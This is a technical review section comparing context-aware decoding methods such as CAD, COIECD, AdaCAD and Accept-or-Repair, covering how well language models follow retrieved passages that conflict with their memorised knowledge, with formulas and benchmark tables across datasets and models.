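COIECD is meant to apply the contrast only to tokens that show a conflict. Yuan and colleagues start from earlier findings that the uncertainty of natural text stays within a narrow band from one token to the next. They reason that a passage that agrees with what the model has learned shouldn't push the next token outside that band.

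Their test starts from a token's information content, *I*(*y*) = −ln *p*<sub>c</sub>(*y*), which is high for tokens that are unlikely given the passage. They subtract *H*<sub>0</sub>, the entropy of the next-token distribution without the passage, and apply softmax:

δ(*y*) = softmax[*I*(*y*) − *H*<sub>0</sub>]

A token breaks the constraint if δ(*y*) is above λ times the largest δ, or below the smallest δ divided by λ. The lower limit applies only if more than one token falls below it. λ is 0.25 in the main experiments.

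At any one step, *H*<sub>0</sub> is the same for every token, and subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change a softmax. The entropy therefore drops out, and δ(*y*) is proportional to 1/*p*<sub>c</sub>(*y*). With λ = 0.25, the lower limit catches every token with more than a quarter of the top token's probability, if there are at least two such tokens. The upper limit catches tokens less than four times as probable as the least probable one, and a model hardly ever picks those.

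As published, the constraint detects when the model, given the passage, assigns similar probabilities to its top tokens. It doesn't compare the passage with the model's memory. A conflict between the two can make these probabilities similar, but so can a hard question or an answer with two good phrasings.

COIECD then scores each token by one of two rules. With *g* = ln *p*<sub>c</sub> − ln *p*<sub>0</sub>, the score is

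- ln *p*<sub>0</sub> + α*g* if the token satisfies the constraint
- ln *p*<sub>c</sub> + α*g* if it breaks the constraint

Yuan and colleagues say the rule for satisfying tokens relies more on parametric knowledge, but at their setting of α = 1 it becomes ln *p*<sub>0</sub> + ln *p*<sub>c</sub> − ln *p*<sub>0</sub> = ln *p*<sub>c</sub>, which is regular decoding. The rule for breaking tokens becomes 2 ln *p*<sub>c</sub> − ln *p*<sub>0</sub>, which is CAD with *a* = 1. At this setting, COIECD therefore uses CAD for close contests and regular decoding otherwise.

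That protects answers the model is fairly sure of. Suppose "Budapest" had a probability of 0.9 with the passage and 0.99 without it, and "Debrecen" had the remaining probability in each case. CAD would give "Debrecen" 55%. With COIECD, "Debrecen" has less than a quarter of the top probability, so regular decoding applies and "Budapest" keeps its 90%. In the original example, where the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, both tokens break the constraint and COIECD makes the same mistake as CAD.

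The paper's results confirm this algebra. With λ = 1, no token can break the constraint, so every token gets the score (1 − α) ln *p*<sub>0</sub> + α ln *p*<sub>c</sub>, which is CAD with *a* = α − 1. The table shows exact match for LLaMA2-13B on Natural Questions at λ = 1.

| α | Equivalent method | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No passage | 14.25 |
| 1 | Regular decoding | 46.48 |
| 1.5 | CAD, *a* = 0.5 | 46.79 |
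| 2 | CAD, *a* = 1 | 35.75 |

The paper's main results list 46.48 for regular decoding and 46.79 for CAD, which matches the table. The LLaMA2-7B scores also match. But the paper describes CAD as the special case of COIECD with λ = 1 and α = 1, while according to its own scores that case is regular decoding.

The match also indicates that the CAD baseline on Natural Questions used a contrast strength of 0.5, whereas COIECD uses the equivalent of 1 in close contests. Comparing the two therefore changes both where the contrast applies and how strong it is.

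In *Accept or Repair*, Lee and colleagues ran COIECD with α = 2 because that value gave the best average on their development set. At that setting, COIECD applies CAD with *a* = 1 to tokens that satisfy its constraint and *a* = 2 to tokens that break it, so it never returns to regular decoding. This probably explains why its scores in that study are almost the same as CAD's.

### AdaCAD

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, keep CAD's formula but recalculate its strength at every token. They set *a* to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with and without the passage. If *m* is the average of the two distributions and *H* is entropy in bits, the divergence is

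*a* = *H*(*m*) − [*H*(*p*<sub>c</sub>) + *H*(*p*<sub>0</sub>)]/2

The divergence between the two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. A passage that hardly changes the prediction gets almost no amplification.

The divergence is 0.21 in the Taiwan example, where "Taiwan" ranks first with 61%, and 0.14 in the Budapest example, where "Budapest" narrowly ranks first with 51%. AdaCAD gets both right, while CAD with *a* = 1 gets one wrong, but AdaCAD's margins are much smaller. Its weighting can also be too weak for strong conflicts, because the strength can never exceed 1 and is usually well below it.

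Divergence is an imperfect measure of conflict, because the prediction also changes a great deal when the model has no settled answer from memory and the passage supplies one. The extra weight does little harm in that case, since the passage is the only good source.

For summaries and other long outputs, AdaCAD keeps the strength at 0.3 or higher. The first words of a summary tend to be generic, so the passage barely changes their probabilities, and the divergence alone would give the passage too little weight.

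### No-Worse CAD

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, try to stop models from changing correct answers to wrong ones after reading a passage. In one example, a model correctly answered that the United States and China normalised relations on January 1, 1979. After reading a passage that mentioned an announcement in 1978 but not the date of normalisation, it answered "1978".

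For each token, their method chooses among three sources:

1. If the divergence between the two distributions is at most 0.3, and the top token without the passage leads the runner-up by at least 0.30, use the probabilities without the passage.
2. Otherwise, if the top token with the passage leads by at least 0.05, use the probabilities with the passage.
3. Otherwise, use a fallback such as CAD or CoCoA, a variant that also adjusts the contrast to the model's confidence.

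If the first rule applies at every step and the software always picks the top token, the model gives the same answer as it would without a passage. In the China example, the method kept the 1979 date, which is correct, but a faithful reply would have said that the passage doesn't give the date.

The guarantee holds whether the model's answer from memory is right or wrong. In the Taiwan example, the divergence is 0.21 and "Germany" leads by 0.98 without the passage, so the first rule applies and "Taiwan" falls from 40% to 1%.

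Even on NQ-Swap, the method took 38% of its tokens from the distribution without the passage. Many of those tokens may be harmless, because once a model has written the first half of "Taiwan", both distributions will probably complete the word. The fallback supplied only 1–2% of tokens across the six datasets for which Tao and Agrawal report it. Scores hardly changed in a small test without any fallback, so the method mostly works by switching between memory and passage.

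The table compares the methods on the two invented examples. For COIECD, it assumes λ = 0.25 and α = 1.

| Method | "Taiwan" after the edited passage | "Budapest" after the ordinary passage |
|---|---|---|
| Regular decoding | 40% | 60% |
| CAD, *a* = 0.5 | 84% | 30% |
| CAD, *a* = 1 | 98% | 11% |
| COIECD | 98% | 11% |
| AdaCAD | 61% | 51% |
| No-Worse CAD | 1% | 95% |

The two examples illustrate why a gain on swapped passages often comes with a loss on ordinary ones. They can't be used to rank the methods, because different starting probabilities would give a different order.

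### Factorized contrastive decoding

CAD's second prompt differs from the first in two ways. The passage is gone, and so is the directive to use it. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee and colleagues separate these changes by running the model on two altered prompts:

- The directive view keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge.
- The evidence view keeps the directive but has the passage from another question.

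If *p* is a token's probability under the full prompt, and *p*<sub>D</sub> and *p*<sub>E</sub> are its probabilities under the two views, the token's score is

ln *p* + γ<sub>D</sub>(ln *p* − ln *p*<sub>D</sub>) + γ<sub>E</sub>(ln *p* − ln *p*<sub>E</sub>)

The strengths are γ<sub>D</sub> = 1 for the directive and γ<sub>E</sub> = 0.5 for the evidence.

The method uses separate strengths for the directive and the passage because they affect answers differently. For the typical model, replacing the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's answers 22 times as much as replacing the directive. But the directive mattered mainly when there was a conflict. With original passages instead of swapped ones, its effect fell by 59%, while the passage's effect fell by 31%. The researchers concluded that the directive can be amplified more strongly without disturbing many ordinary answers.

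In the Taiwan example, suppose that "Taiwan" has a probability of 0.2 when the directive tells the model to ignore the passage, and 0.01 when the passage is about something else. Factorized contrastive decoding then gives "Taiwan" a probability of 94%. But the method doesn't always make "Budapest" the most likely answer. If the directive made no difference in that example and the unrelated passage had the same effect as no passage, "Debrecen" would still be the most likely answer at 70%, as it is with CAD at half strength.

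Two of the baselines each use only one of the views. Instructive Decoding contrasts the full prompt with one that gives the opposite instruction, and random-passage contrast uses one with an unrelated passage. Both apply CAD's formula to their altered prompt.

### Accept-or-Repair

The decoding methods so far correct every answer, or decide token by token, without checking whether the regular answer was already in the passage. Accept-or-Repair, from Lee and colleagues, makes that check first:

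1. Sample an answer with regular decoding. If its words occur in the passage, together and in order, return it.
2. If they don't, sample a memory answer without the passage.
3. Generate a replacement with CAD. If it fails the checks, try again with Instructive Decoding.
4. Return the first replacement that occurs in the passage and isn't the rejected memory answer. If neither qualifies, return the first one that at least avoids the memory answer, or else the original reply.

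On short free-form questions, the method rejects a memory answer only if that answer doesn't appear in the passage. On multiple-choice questions, it blocks the memory answer's letter when another option matches the passage better.

In one passage, the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had the two longest winning streaks, the longer of which was 111 games. When asked how many games in a row the team had won, Qwen3-8B answered "111" with regular sampling and "two" with CAD. Accept-or-Repair kept "111" because it found that answer in the passage.

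The check works especially well on swapped passages, because a model that repeats the original answer will almost always fail. On NQ-Swap, it caught 99.5% of such replies. Real conflicts are often less clear-cut. For example, a news report about a new chief executive may well name the old one, so a model that gives the old name would pass.

"Yes" and "no" always pass the check on free-form questions, even if the passage contains neither word. StrategyQA's answers are all "yes" or "no", so Accept-or-Repair would accept every readable answer there and do no better than regular sampling. The researchers didn't test it on that dataset.

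### Access and computing cost

CAD needs two runs of the model for every token, and Yuan and colleagues put the cost of CAD and COIECD at double that of regular decoding. Lee and colleagues, on the other hand, report only 1.18 times the cost of regular sampling. They count the tokens that the model processes, and the second prompt is short because it has no passage. With a 300-token prompt, a 50-token prompt without the passage and a five-token answer, the ratio is

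(300 + 5 + 50 + 5)/(300 + 5) = 1.18

For a 1,000-token answer, the same sum gives 1.81, so the saving mostly disappears in long outputs.

The table lists what each method requires. The decimal figures come from the two papers by Lee and colleagues and are for short answers. The entries for demonstrations and retrained models follow from how those methods work.

| Method | Access required | Tokens processed, relative to regular sampling |
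|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | Text only | 1.03 |
| Counterfactual demonstrations | Text only, plus a store of edited examples | Up to about 17, if all passages are equally long |
| Training on swapped passages, Context-DPO | The model's parameters | 1 after training |
| ParamMute | The model's parameters and internal activity | 1 after training |
| CAD, AdaCAD, COIECD, No-Worse CAD | Token probabilities | 1.18 |
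| Accept-or-Repair | Token probabilities | 1.71 |
| Random-passage contrast | Token probabilities | 2.00 |
| Instructive Decoding | Token probabilities | 2.01 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | Token probabilities | 3.1 |

Running time doesn't always follow the token count. On Qwen3-8B, Accept-or-Repair took 1.30 times as long as regular sampling on ordinary passages, about the same as CAD's 1.32, because it returns most answers after the first check. Factorized contrastive decoding took 3.1 times as long. Tao and Agrawal found that No-Worse CAD took between 0.88 and 1.01 times as long as the contrastive method it used as its fallback, so its extra rules added almost no running time.

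Which methods can be run often depends on access to the model. Tao and Agrawal couldn't run CAD or No-Worse CAD on the two GPT-5 models in their study because they had no access to the models' token probabilities. They could still compare the models' answers with and without the passage.

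## Results across datasets

A method that makes a model follow its passage on one dataset may have little effect on another, or even make results worse. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues ran LLaMA2-13B on three datasets with ordinary passages and on Counterfacts, which has Natural Questions passages with swapped answers. The table gives exact match (accuracy for StrategyQA) and, in brackets, the change from regular decoding.

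| Dataset | Regular decoding | CAD | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.48 | 46.79 (+0.31) | 47.42 (+0.94) |
| SQuAD | 54.46 | 56.46 (+2.00) | 57.10 (+2.64) |
| StrategyQA | 81.09 | 85.50 (+4.41) | 85.76 (+4.67) |
| Counterfacts | 61.67 | 68.76 (+7.09) | 68.30 (+6.63) |

COIECD scored highest on the three ordinary datasets, and CAD scored highest on Counterfacts. CAD answered about seven more questions per hundred correctly than regular decoding on Counterfacts, but it gained only 0.31 points on Natural Questions, or about 12 questions in 4,000. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, CAD fell below regular decoding in three of six settings, while COIECD stayed 2.0 to 4.5 points above it in all six.

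CAD's scores also depend on choosing the right strength. Yuan and colleagues note that it needs a strength of 0.5 for ordinary datasets and 1 for Counterfacts. At a strength of 1, its score on Natural Questions falls almost 11 points below regular decoding. A user who doesn't know which passages contain conflicts can't tell which strength to use.

### How many conflicts a method needs

The next table splits the changes by whether LLaMA2-13B could answer the question without the passage. Yuan and colleagues call an item conflicting if the model couldn't, so many of their conflicting items are really unknown items.

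| Dataset | Share of conflicting items | CAD, conflicting | CAD, other | COIECD, conflicting | COIECD, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 77% | +2.08 | −5.55 | +1.43 | −0.68 |
| SQuAD | 82% | +2.86 | −1.97 | +3.17 | +0.19 |
| StrategyQA | 39% | +19.95 | −7.21 | +22.93 | −5.74 |

Suppose that a method gains *G* points on conflicting items and loses *L* points on the others. If a share *c* of the items are conflicting, the overall change is

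*cG* − (1 − *c*)*L*

which is positive only if

*c* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

For CAD on Natural Questions, the break-even share is 5.55/(2.08 + 5.55), or 73%. The actual share was 77%, so CAD came out slightly ahead. Its break-even share on SQuAD is only 41%. COIECD has a break-even share of 32% on Natural Questions and gains on both kinds of item on SQuAD. The cruder contrastive decoding that Yuan and colleagues also tested has break-even shares of 81% on Natural Questions and 86% on SQuAD. Both are just above the actual shares, so it lost points on both datasets.

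A model that knows more answers has fewer conflicting items under this rule. The scores Yuan and colleagues report for GPT-3.5, by group and overall, imply that about 66% of Natural Questions items are conflicting for that model. If CAD affected GPT-3.5 as it affected LLaMA2-13B, it would lower the overall score by about half a point. Nobody ran that test, but the calculation illustrates how the same method can stop improving scores as models learn more.

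The large changes on StrategyQA are due partly to how conflicting items are defined. On a yes/no question, an item counts as conflicting when the model's answer without the paragraphs is wrong. Anything that pushes the model away from that first answer will therefore raise accuracy on conflicting items and lower it on the rest. A method that always reversed the first answer would score 100% on conflicting items and 0% on the others. CAD did better than blind reversal would, since it gained 7.9 points of overall accuracy from the conflicting items and lost 4.4 from the others. The paragraphs evidently influenced which answers CAD changed, but the gain of 19.95 points greatly overstates how much more it used them.

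### Edited and natural conflicts

Yuan and colleagues also varied the share of conflicts. They mixed Natural Questions items that LLaMA2-13B could answer on its own with either conflicting items from the same dataset or edited items from Counterfacts. Their group scores give the following averages for a mixture with 60% conflicts.

| Source of the conflicts | Regular decoding | CAD | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|
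| Natural Questions | 52.3 | 51.3 | 52.9 |
| Counterfacts | 66.2 | 68.3 | 69.9 |

CAD comes last on the natural conflicts, with a break-even share of 73%, but beats regular decoding on the edited ones, where its break-even share is 44%. These figures support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that counterfactual data alone can't establish how good a decoding method is.

When all the items are conflicts, however, the order of the methods is the same on both kinds of data, with CAD ahead of COIECD and COIECD ahead of regular decoding. CAD's gain is 2.08 points on natural conflicts and 7.09 on edited ones. Strict matching doesn't explain this difference, because the corresponding gains in F1 are 2.78 and 8.57 points.

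Yuan and colleagues suggest that natural conflicts may be subtler. The gap may also arise because their natural conflicts exclude every question the model can answer without the context, while Counterfacts includes some of these questions. CAD has more to override when the model has firmly memorized the original answer. CAD also needs a higher strength on Counterfacts, which may account for part of the gap.

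### Six models on five datasets

The most detailed recent comparison comes from two 2026 papers by Lee and colleagues, with overlapping teams, on Accept-or-Repair and on factorized contrastive decoding. Both papers use the same runs for the older methods, so their results for those methods count as one re-test. The table shows the change in points from regular sampling, averaged over six models. NQ-Original pairs the NQ-Swap questions with their unedited passages.

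| Method | NQ-Swap | FaithEval | NQ-Original | SQuAD | HotpotQA | Counterfactual average | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | +5.5 | +10.1 | −3.5 | +0.1 | −2.7 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| COIECD | +5.3 | +10.1 | −3.3 | 0.0 | −2.4 | +7.7 | −1.9 |
| AdaCAD | +4.5 | +1.9 | −0.4 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| No-Worse CAD | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Strict prompt | +3.4 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
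| Factorized contrastive decoding | +8.0 | +6.4 | +0.3 | +1.9 | +0.3 | +7.2 | +0.8 |
| Accept-or-Repair | +8.3 | +16.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +1.7 | +12.5 | +2.3 |

A researcher who used SQuAD as the only ordinary dataset would miss CAD's loss in performance on ordinary passages. This is probably because models can answer few SQuAD questions from memory, and CAD hurts performance most when the model already knows the answer. Among ordinary answers that occurred in the passage, CAD lowered F1 by 3.0 points when the model gave the answer a probability below 1% without the passage, and by 7.4 points when the probability was at least 50%.

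NQ-Swap and NQ-Original allow a cleaner break-even calculation than the 2024 data because they have the same questions and differ only in their passages. CAD gains 5.5 points on NQ-Swap and loses 3.5 on NQ-Original, so it raises the average only if more than 39% of the passages are edited. In a search system whose pages mostly agree with what the model has learned, the share of conflicting pages would be well below 39%.

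COIECD is designed to avoid losses on ordinary passages, but it lost 1.9 points on them at the setting Lee and colleagues used. They chose each method's setting by averaging its gains on counterfactual and ordinary passages with equal weight. This in effect assumes that half of all passages are counterfactual, which favours strong corrections. At the setting recommended in COIECD's own paper, the method gained 0.2 points on ordinary passages and 1.9 on counterfactual ones, but the latter gain was three-quarters smaller than at the setting Lee and colleagues chose.

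None of the five No-Worse CAD thresholds that Lee and colleagues tried gained more than 0.3 points on counterfactual passages.

Factorized contrastive decoding gains almost as much as CAD on counterfactual passages, without CAD's loss on ordinary ones. Its small gain on ordinary passages is due to Mistral-7B's shorter answers. Lee and colleagues also varied the relative weight of counterfactual and ordinary passages. Their method beat sampling, CAD, AdaCAD, random-passage contrast and Instructive Decoding for every share of counterfactual passages up to 82%, above which CAD was better.

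### Why Accept-or-Repair leads

Accept-or-Repair has the highest score on all five datasets, partly because it keeps answers that already occur in the passage. On ordinary passages, CAD lost 3.4 points by changing such answers and gained 1.3 points on the rest. When Lee and colleagues applied CAD only to answers that didn't occur in the passage, its result on ordinary passages went from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.3, and its counterfactual score barely changed.

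The check matches words, which suits SQuAD, HotpotQA and the two versions of Natural Questions because their answers are mostly phrases copied from the text. It still makes some errors there, such as rejecting "Ghana" if the passage contains only "Ghanaian". Lee and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers, or answers that combine information from several places, would need a different check. In a test with one-sentence answers, Accept-or-Repair raised the share of replies containing the right answer by 8.4 points on NQ-Swap, 0.4 on NQ-Original and 1.0 on SQuAD.

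The 16.8-point gain on FaithEval also owes much to word matching. Blocking memory answers whose words fit the passage less well than another option's raised the accuracy of regular sampling from 63.6% to 74.5%. Lee and colleagues also chose options by word matching alone, without a language model, and scored 61.4%. A method can therefore do well on this part of FaithEval without improving a model's understanding of the passage. Without FaithEval, Accept-or-Repair's lead over the next-best method shrank to 1.6 points.

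Accept-or-Repair's gain on ordinary passages is less certain than its gain on counterfactual ones. The gain on ordinary passages falls from 2.3 points to 0.6 if any free-form reply containing the reference answer counts as correct, while CAD's loss shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.1. With a Qwen model as judge, Accept-or-Repair gained only 0.3 points on ordinary passages and 3.9 on NQ-Swap. But the judge wrongly rejected 35% of the NQ-Swap replies that matched the reference answer exactly, and counting those as correct raises the NQ-Swap gain to 7.8 points.

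### New datasets with the same settings

Lee and colleagues picked their settings using held-back questions from the same five datasets. To see whether the results carried over, they kept those settings and tested on ConFiQA's counterfactual passages. They also tested on ordinary passages from ConFiQA, TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The table gives the changes from regular sampling.

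| Method | ConFiQA, counterfactual | New ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | +3.5 | −1.8 |
| COIECD | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| No-Worse CAD | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Strict prompt | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | +7.1 | Not tested |
| Accept-or-Repair | +7.3 | +1.2 |

The methods rank in much the same order as before, but CAD and COIECD gain less than half as much on ConFiQA as on the first two counterfactual datasets. The strict prompt does as well as either of them. It also does not reduce performance on ordinary passages and requires no access to token probabilities. A study that compared CAD only with a plain prompt would not show this.

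On ConFiQA, Lee and colleagues report that CAD gained 4.0 points when the question depended on a single false fact and 2.7 when several facts in a chain were false. The gain from factorized contrastive decoding was larger with several false facts (8.3 points) than with one (6.5).

Adding irrelevant text changed the results little. When Lee and colleagues placed each NQ-Swap or NQ-Original passage among four passages from other questions, CAD gained 5.0 points on NQ-Swap and lost 4.2 on NQ-Original. Accept-or-Repair gained 7.4 points on NQ-Swap and 2.8 on NQ-Original.

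### Four more datasets from another team

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested CAD and COIECD independently in *FaithfulRAG*. Their own method, FaithfulRAG, has the model write statements about the question from memory, then uses them to select related parts of the passage. The model reasons about these parts and any disagreement with its statements before it answers.

"SQuAD" and "MuSiQue" in this study are counterfactual versions, in which other researchers replaced the correct names with wrong ones. RealtimeQA has questions about recent news, and some of its passages are irrelevant. A reply counts as right if it contains the reference answer. The table shows results averaged across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with the change from an ordinary prompt in brackets.

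| Method | FaithEval | RealtimeQA | MuSiQue, edited | SQuAD, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 59.4 | 66.1 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Opinion-based prompt with instruction | 62.4 (+3.0) | 69.3 (+3.2) | 71.8 (+1.6) | 71.1 (+2.7) |
| CAD | 62.3 (+2.9) | 64.9 (−1.2) | 71.6 (+1.4) | 70.5 (+2.2) |
| COIECD | 64.3 (+4.8) | 66.7 (+0.6) | 69.0 (−1.2) | 69.3 (+1.0) |
| FaithfulRAG | 77.8 (+18.3) | 80.8 (+14.8) | 78.8 (+8.6) | 83.4 (+15.1) |

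COIECD does better than CAD on FaithEval and RealtimeQA, but worse on the two edited datasets. The opinion-based prompt improves results on all four datasets and does better than CAD on each, which again suggests that changing the prompt's wording can work as well as changing the decoding method. FaithfulRAG improves results far more than any of these, but it needs several extra generation steps, and the comparison comes from the team that designed it.

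CAD gains so little partly because it reduces one kind of error but increases another. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the edited SQuAD passages, CAD cut how often Llama-3.1-8B repeated its memory answer from 16.4% to 10.7% of items. But the model gave some other wrong answer taken from the passage on 12.5% of items, up from 7.1%, and the total error rate fell only from 30.5% to 28.7%. CAD had made the model rely more on the passage, but the model often picked the wrong part of it. A memorisation ratio would have shown only the drop in memory answers.

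The breakdown for COIECD looks similar, with fewer memory answers and many more wrong phrases from the passage. This breakdown is less reliable, because its error rates on SQuAD add up to 35.0%, while the accuracy in the main results implies a total error rate of 28.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-8B on the unedited versions. On SQuAD, accuracy was 95.2% with an ordinary prompt, 91.1% with CAD, 95.1% with COIECD and 96.6% with FaithfulRAG. On MuSiQue, it was 84.0%, 81.9%, 83.3% and 85.3%, respectively. COIECD kept accuracy close to that of the ordinary prompt, as its designers intended. CAD lowered accuracy on SQuAD by 4.1 points, compared with an average change of +0.1 in the six-model test. The two studies differ in their models, prompts, questions and scoring, so a result for CAD on SQuAD in one may not hold in the other, even with unedited passages.

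### Simple facts and real web pages

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on 11 models, using relevant, conflicting and irrelevant contexts. The techniques were fine-tuning, prompting, having the model check its own work, two ways of suppressing parts of the network, and two decoding methods, including COIECD.

Their three datasets run from artificial to realistic:

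- CounterFact has single sentences such as one about where Barack Obama was born, with a true or a false place. The researchers built this set themselves, following Meng and colleagues' procedure, from facts that the model Pythia-6.9B had memorised.
- Natural Questions has ordinary passages, passages with swapped answers, and irrelevant paragraphs from the same Wikipedia page as the right one.
- DRUID has real claims and evidence from the internet. The model must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

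Many of the techniques did better on the simple artificial data than on the realistic data, and Hagström and colleagues describe performance on the artificial data as inflated. Most techniques also failed to handle all three kinds of context well. This agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found for edited and natural conflicts, but Hagström and colleagues tested many more models and methods other than decoding.

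CUB is probably a favourable test of the techniques in one respect. Hagström and colleagues tuned most of the techniques that have adjustable settings separately for each dataset, using 198 of its items. A developer who had to use one setting for all kinds of text would have a harder task.

Two details limit how well the scores measure context-faithfulness. When the context is irrelevant, a model gets credit for repeating its memorised answer, though a faithful reply would state that the context lacks the answer. Also, all 11 models had memorised at least 70% of the facts behind the CounterFact items, but some models may not know the rest. Only 0.4% of DRUID's 4,302 items have irrelevant contexts, so it mainly tests the other two kinds of context.

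CUB, FaithfulRAG and both papers by Lee and colleagues leave out StrategyQA. The evidence that CAD and COIECD improve results on that dataset therefore still comes from Yuan and colleagues' tests of models from 2022 and 2023, which were affected by guessing and unreadable answers. DRUID is the closest replacement because it also requires the model to draw a conclusion from evidence and choose from a few fixed answers.

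### Trained methods on new data

When Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to their training data in 2021, exact match rose by 7.1 points on Natural Questions items whose answers had not appeared in training and by 4.4 points on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Exact match fell only on the original training questions, where memorised answers had been an advantage. The gain on NewsQA is good evidence that the effect extends beyond one source of text, although both datasets ask for short answers found in a passage.

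Results are less even for models trained specifically to answer from retrieved text. Zhang and colleagues tested ChatQA-2.0, which they list as based on Llama-3.1-8B. It scored higher than the standard instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B by 9.4 points on the edited MuSiQue passages, 5.9 on edited SQuAD and 1.9 on FaithEval. On RealtimeQA, where some passages are irrelevant, it scored 9.8 points lower. The two models differ in much of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but training on passages that usually contain the answer may leave a model less prepared for passages that don't.

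## Results across model families and sizes

Context-aware decoding (CAD) more than doubled how often OPT-6.7B gave the answer from the passage on Counterfacts, but it made FLAN-T5-3B give that answer less often. Yuan and colleagues ran CAD on the same questions with six models, two sizes from each of three families. The table shows how much CAD changed exact match (accuracy for StrategyQA) compared with regular decoding.

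| Model | Counterfacts, regular decoding | Counterfacts, change | Natural Questions, change | SQuAD, change | StrategyQA, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 18.15 | +21.95 | +9.41 | +7.97 | +5.59 |
| OPT-13B | 19.55 | +20.89 | +3.65 | +7.10 | +0.52 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 67.86 | +5.25 | +0.44 | +2.23 | −4.76 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 61.67 | +7.09 | +0.31 | +2.00 | +4.41 |
| FLAN-T5-3B | 74.56 | −6.33 | −7.09 | −2.58 | +1.62 |
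| FLAN-T5-11B | 71.79 | −4.40 | −2.50 | +2.25 | −0.39 |

COIECD's results varied less than CAD's. On the three ordinary datasets, COIECD beat regular decoding in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 13 for CAD. It also raised both FLAN-T5 models' scores on Counterfacts, by 3.04 and 3.50 points. COIECD leaves many tokens unadjusted, so it has fewer chances to make a good answer worse.

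### Why the same method helps one model and hurts another

OPT's large gains start from very low scores. With regular decoding, OPT-6.7B gave an exact answer to only 21.49% of SQuAD questions, whose passages rarely contradict anything it has learned, compared with 71.20% for FLAN-T5-3B. OPT was evidently bad at giving short answers from a passage, with or without a conflict. It had also learned almost none of the Natural Questions answers, so CAD had few correct memories to override. Most of the 21.95-point gain must have come from something else, perhaps from pushing the model towards names that appear in the passage.

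FLAN-T5's scores fell with CAD partly because the wording of its answers changed. On Counterfacts, CAD lowered FLAN-T5-3B's exact match by 6.33 points but its F1 by only 1.56, so many of the answers that no longer matched probably still contained part of the right name. Instruction training may have taught FLAN-T5 to give answers in the expected form, and CAD may have disrupted this. But on Natural Questions its F1 fell by 5.01 points, which is too much for wording alone to explain.

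Instruction training doesn't generally make CAD harmful. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee and colleagues tested six newer instruction-trained models, and CAD raised every model's NQ-Swap score, by amounts ranging from 0.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 12.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The results for the two LLaMA2 models are harder to explain. On StrategyQA, CAD lowered the 7B model's accuracy and raised the 13B model's, even though the two had almost the same accuracy with regular decoding (79.69% and 81.09%) and each got about 40% of the questions wrong without the paragraphs. Neither a weak starting score nor a lack of knowledge can therefore account for the difference. Most of it comes from the questions the models got wrong without the paragraphs, where CAD added 3.46 points for the 7B model and 19.95 for the 13B model. A strong bias towards one answer could produce such a gap, and it would help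 to know how often each model answered "yes" with and without the paragraphs.

Using one strength for every model is also a problem, because the same strength can hurt one model more than another. On Natural Questions, a CAD strength of 1 lowered LLaMA2-13B's score by almost 11 points and LLaMA2-7B's by only 5.10.

### Newer models

The next table breaks down Lee and colleagues' results by model for CAD, Instructive Decoding and factorized contrastive decoding (FCD). Each cell gives the change in score from regular sampling, first on counterfactual passages and then on ordinary ones. These figures come from rounded scores and may be off by 0.1. Qwen3-32B was not one of the six models used to choose the settings.

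| Model | CAD | Instructive Decoding | FCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.6 / −2.2 | −1.1 / −3.3 | +1.7 / −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.7 / −0.8 | +6.4 / +1.0 | +6.0 / +1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +9.3 / −1.4 | +7.0 / −0.4 | +7.3 / −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +8.9 / −2.3 | +5.6 / +0.7 | +6.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 / −5.6 | +4.6 / −3.6 | +8.1 / −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +11.7 / −6.2 | +8.1 / −4.3 | +10.9 / −1.7 |
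| Mistral-7B | +8.7 / +0.5 | +8.8 / +6.1 | +10.6 / +7.0 |

On ordinary passages, CAD lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score by 6.2 points but slightly raises Mistral-7B's. Mistral-7B's answers also become shorter with CAD. Instructive Decoding ties with FCD for the best overall average on Qwen3-4B, but on Qwen3-1.7B it does worse than plain sampling on both kinds of passage.

Lee and colleagues' measurements suggest why Instructive Decoding lowered Qwen3-1.7B's SQuAD score from 82.0 to 78.3. They replaced the instruction to use the passage with its opposite. On SQuAD, where the passage usually doesn't conflict with the model's memory, this lowered the average log-probability of the model's own words by 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and by only 0.08 for Qwen3-4B. On NQ-Swap, it moved the choice between the passage answer and the memory answer less for the smaller model (1.4 against 4.2 on a logarithmic scale).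 The instruction therefore affects Qwen3-1.7B's wording a lot and its choice of source very little, so amplifying the instruction mostly amplifies its effect on wording.

The ranking of the methods also changes with the model. In this comparison, AdaCAD has the best average over counterfactual and ordinary passages on Qwen3-1.7B, CAD on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and FCD on Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some of these leads are only a few tenths of a point, too small to mean much with 724 to 800 questions per dataset. FCD's advantage is that it stays within 0.7 points of the best method on all six main models.

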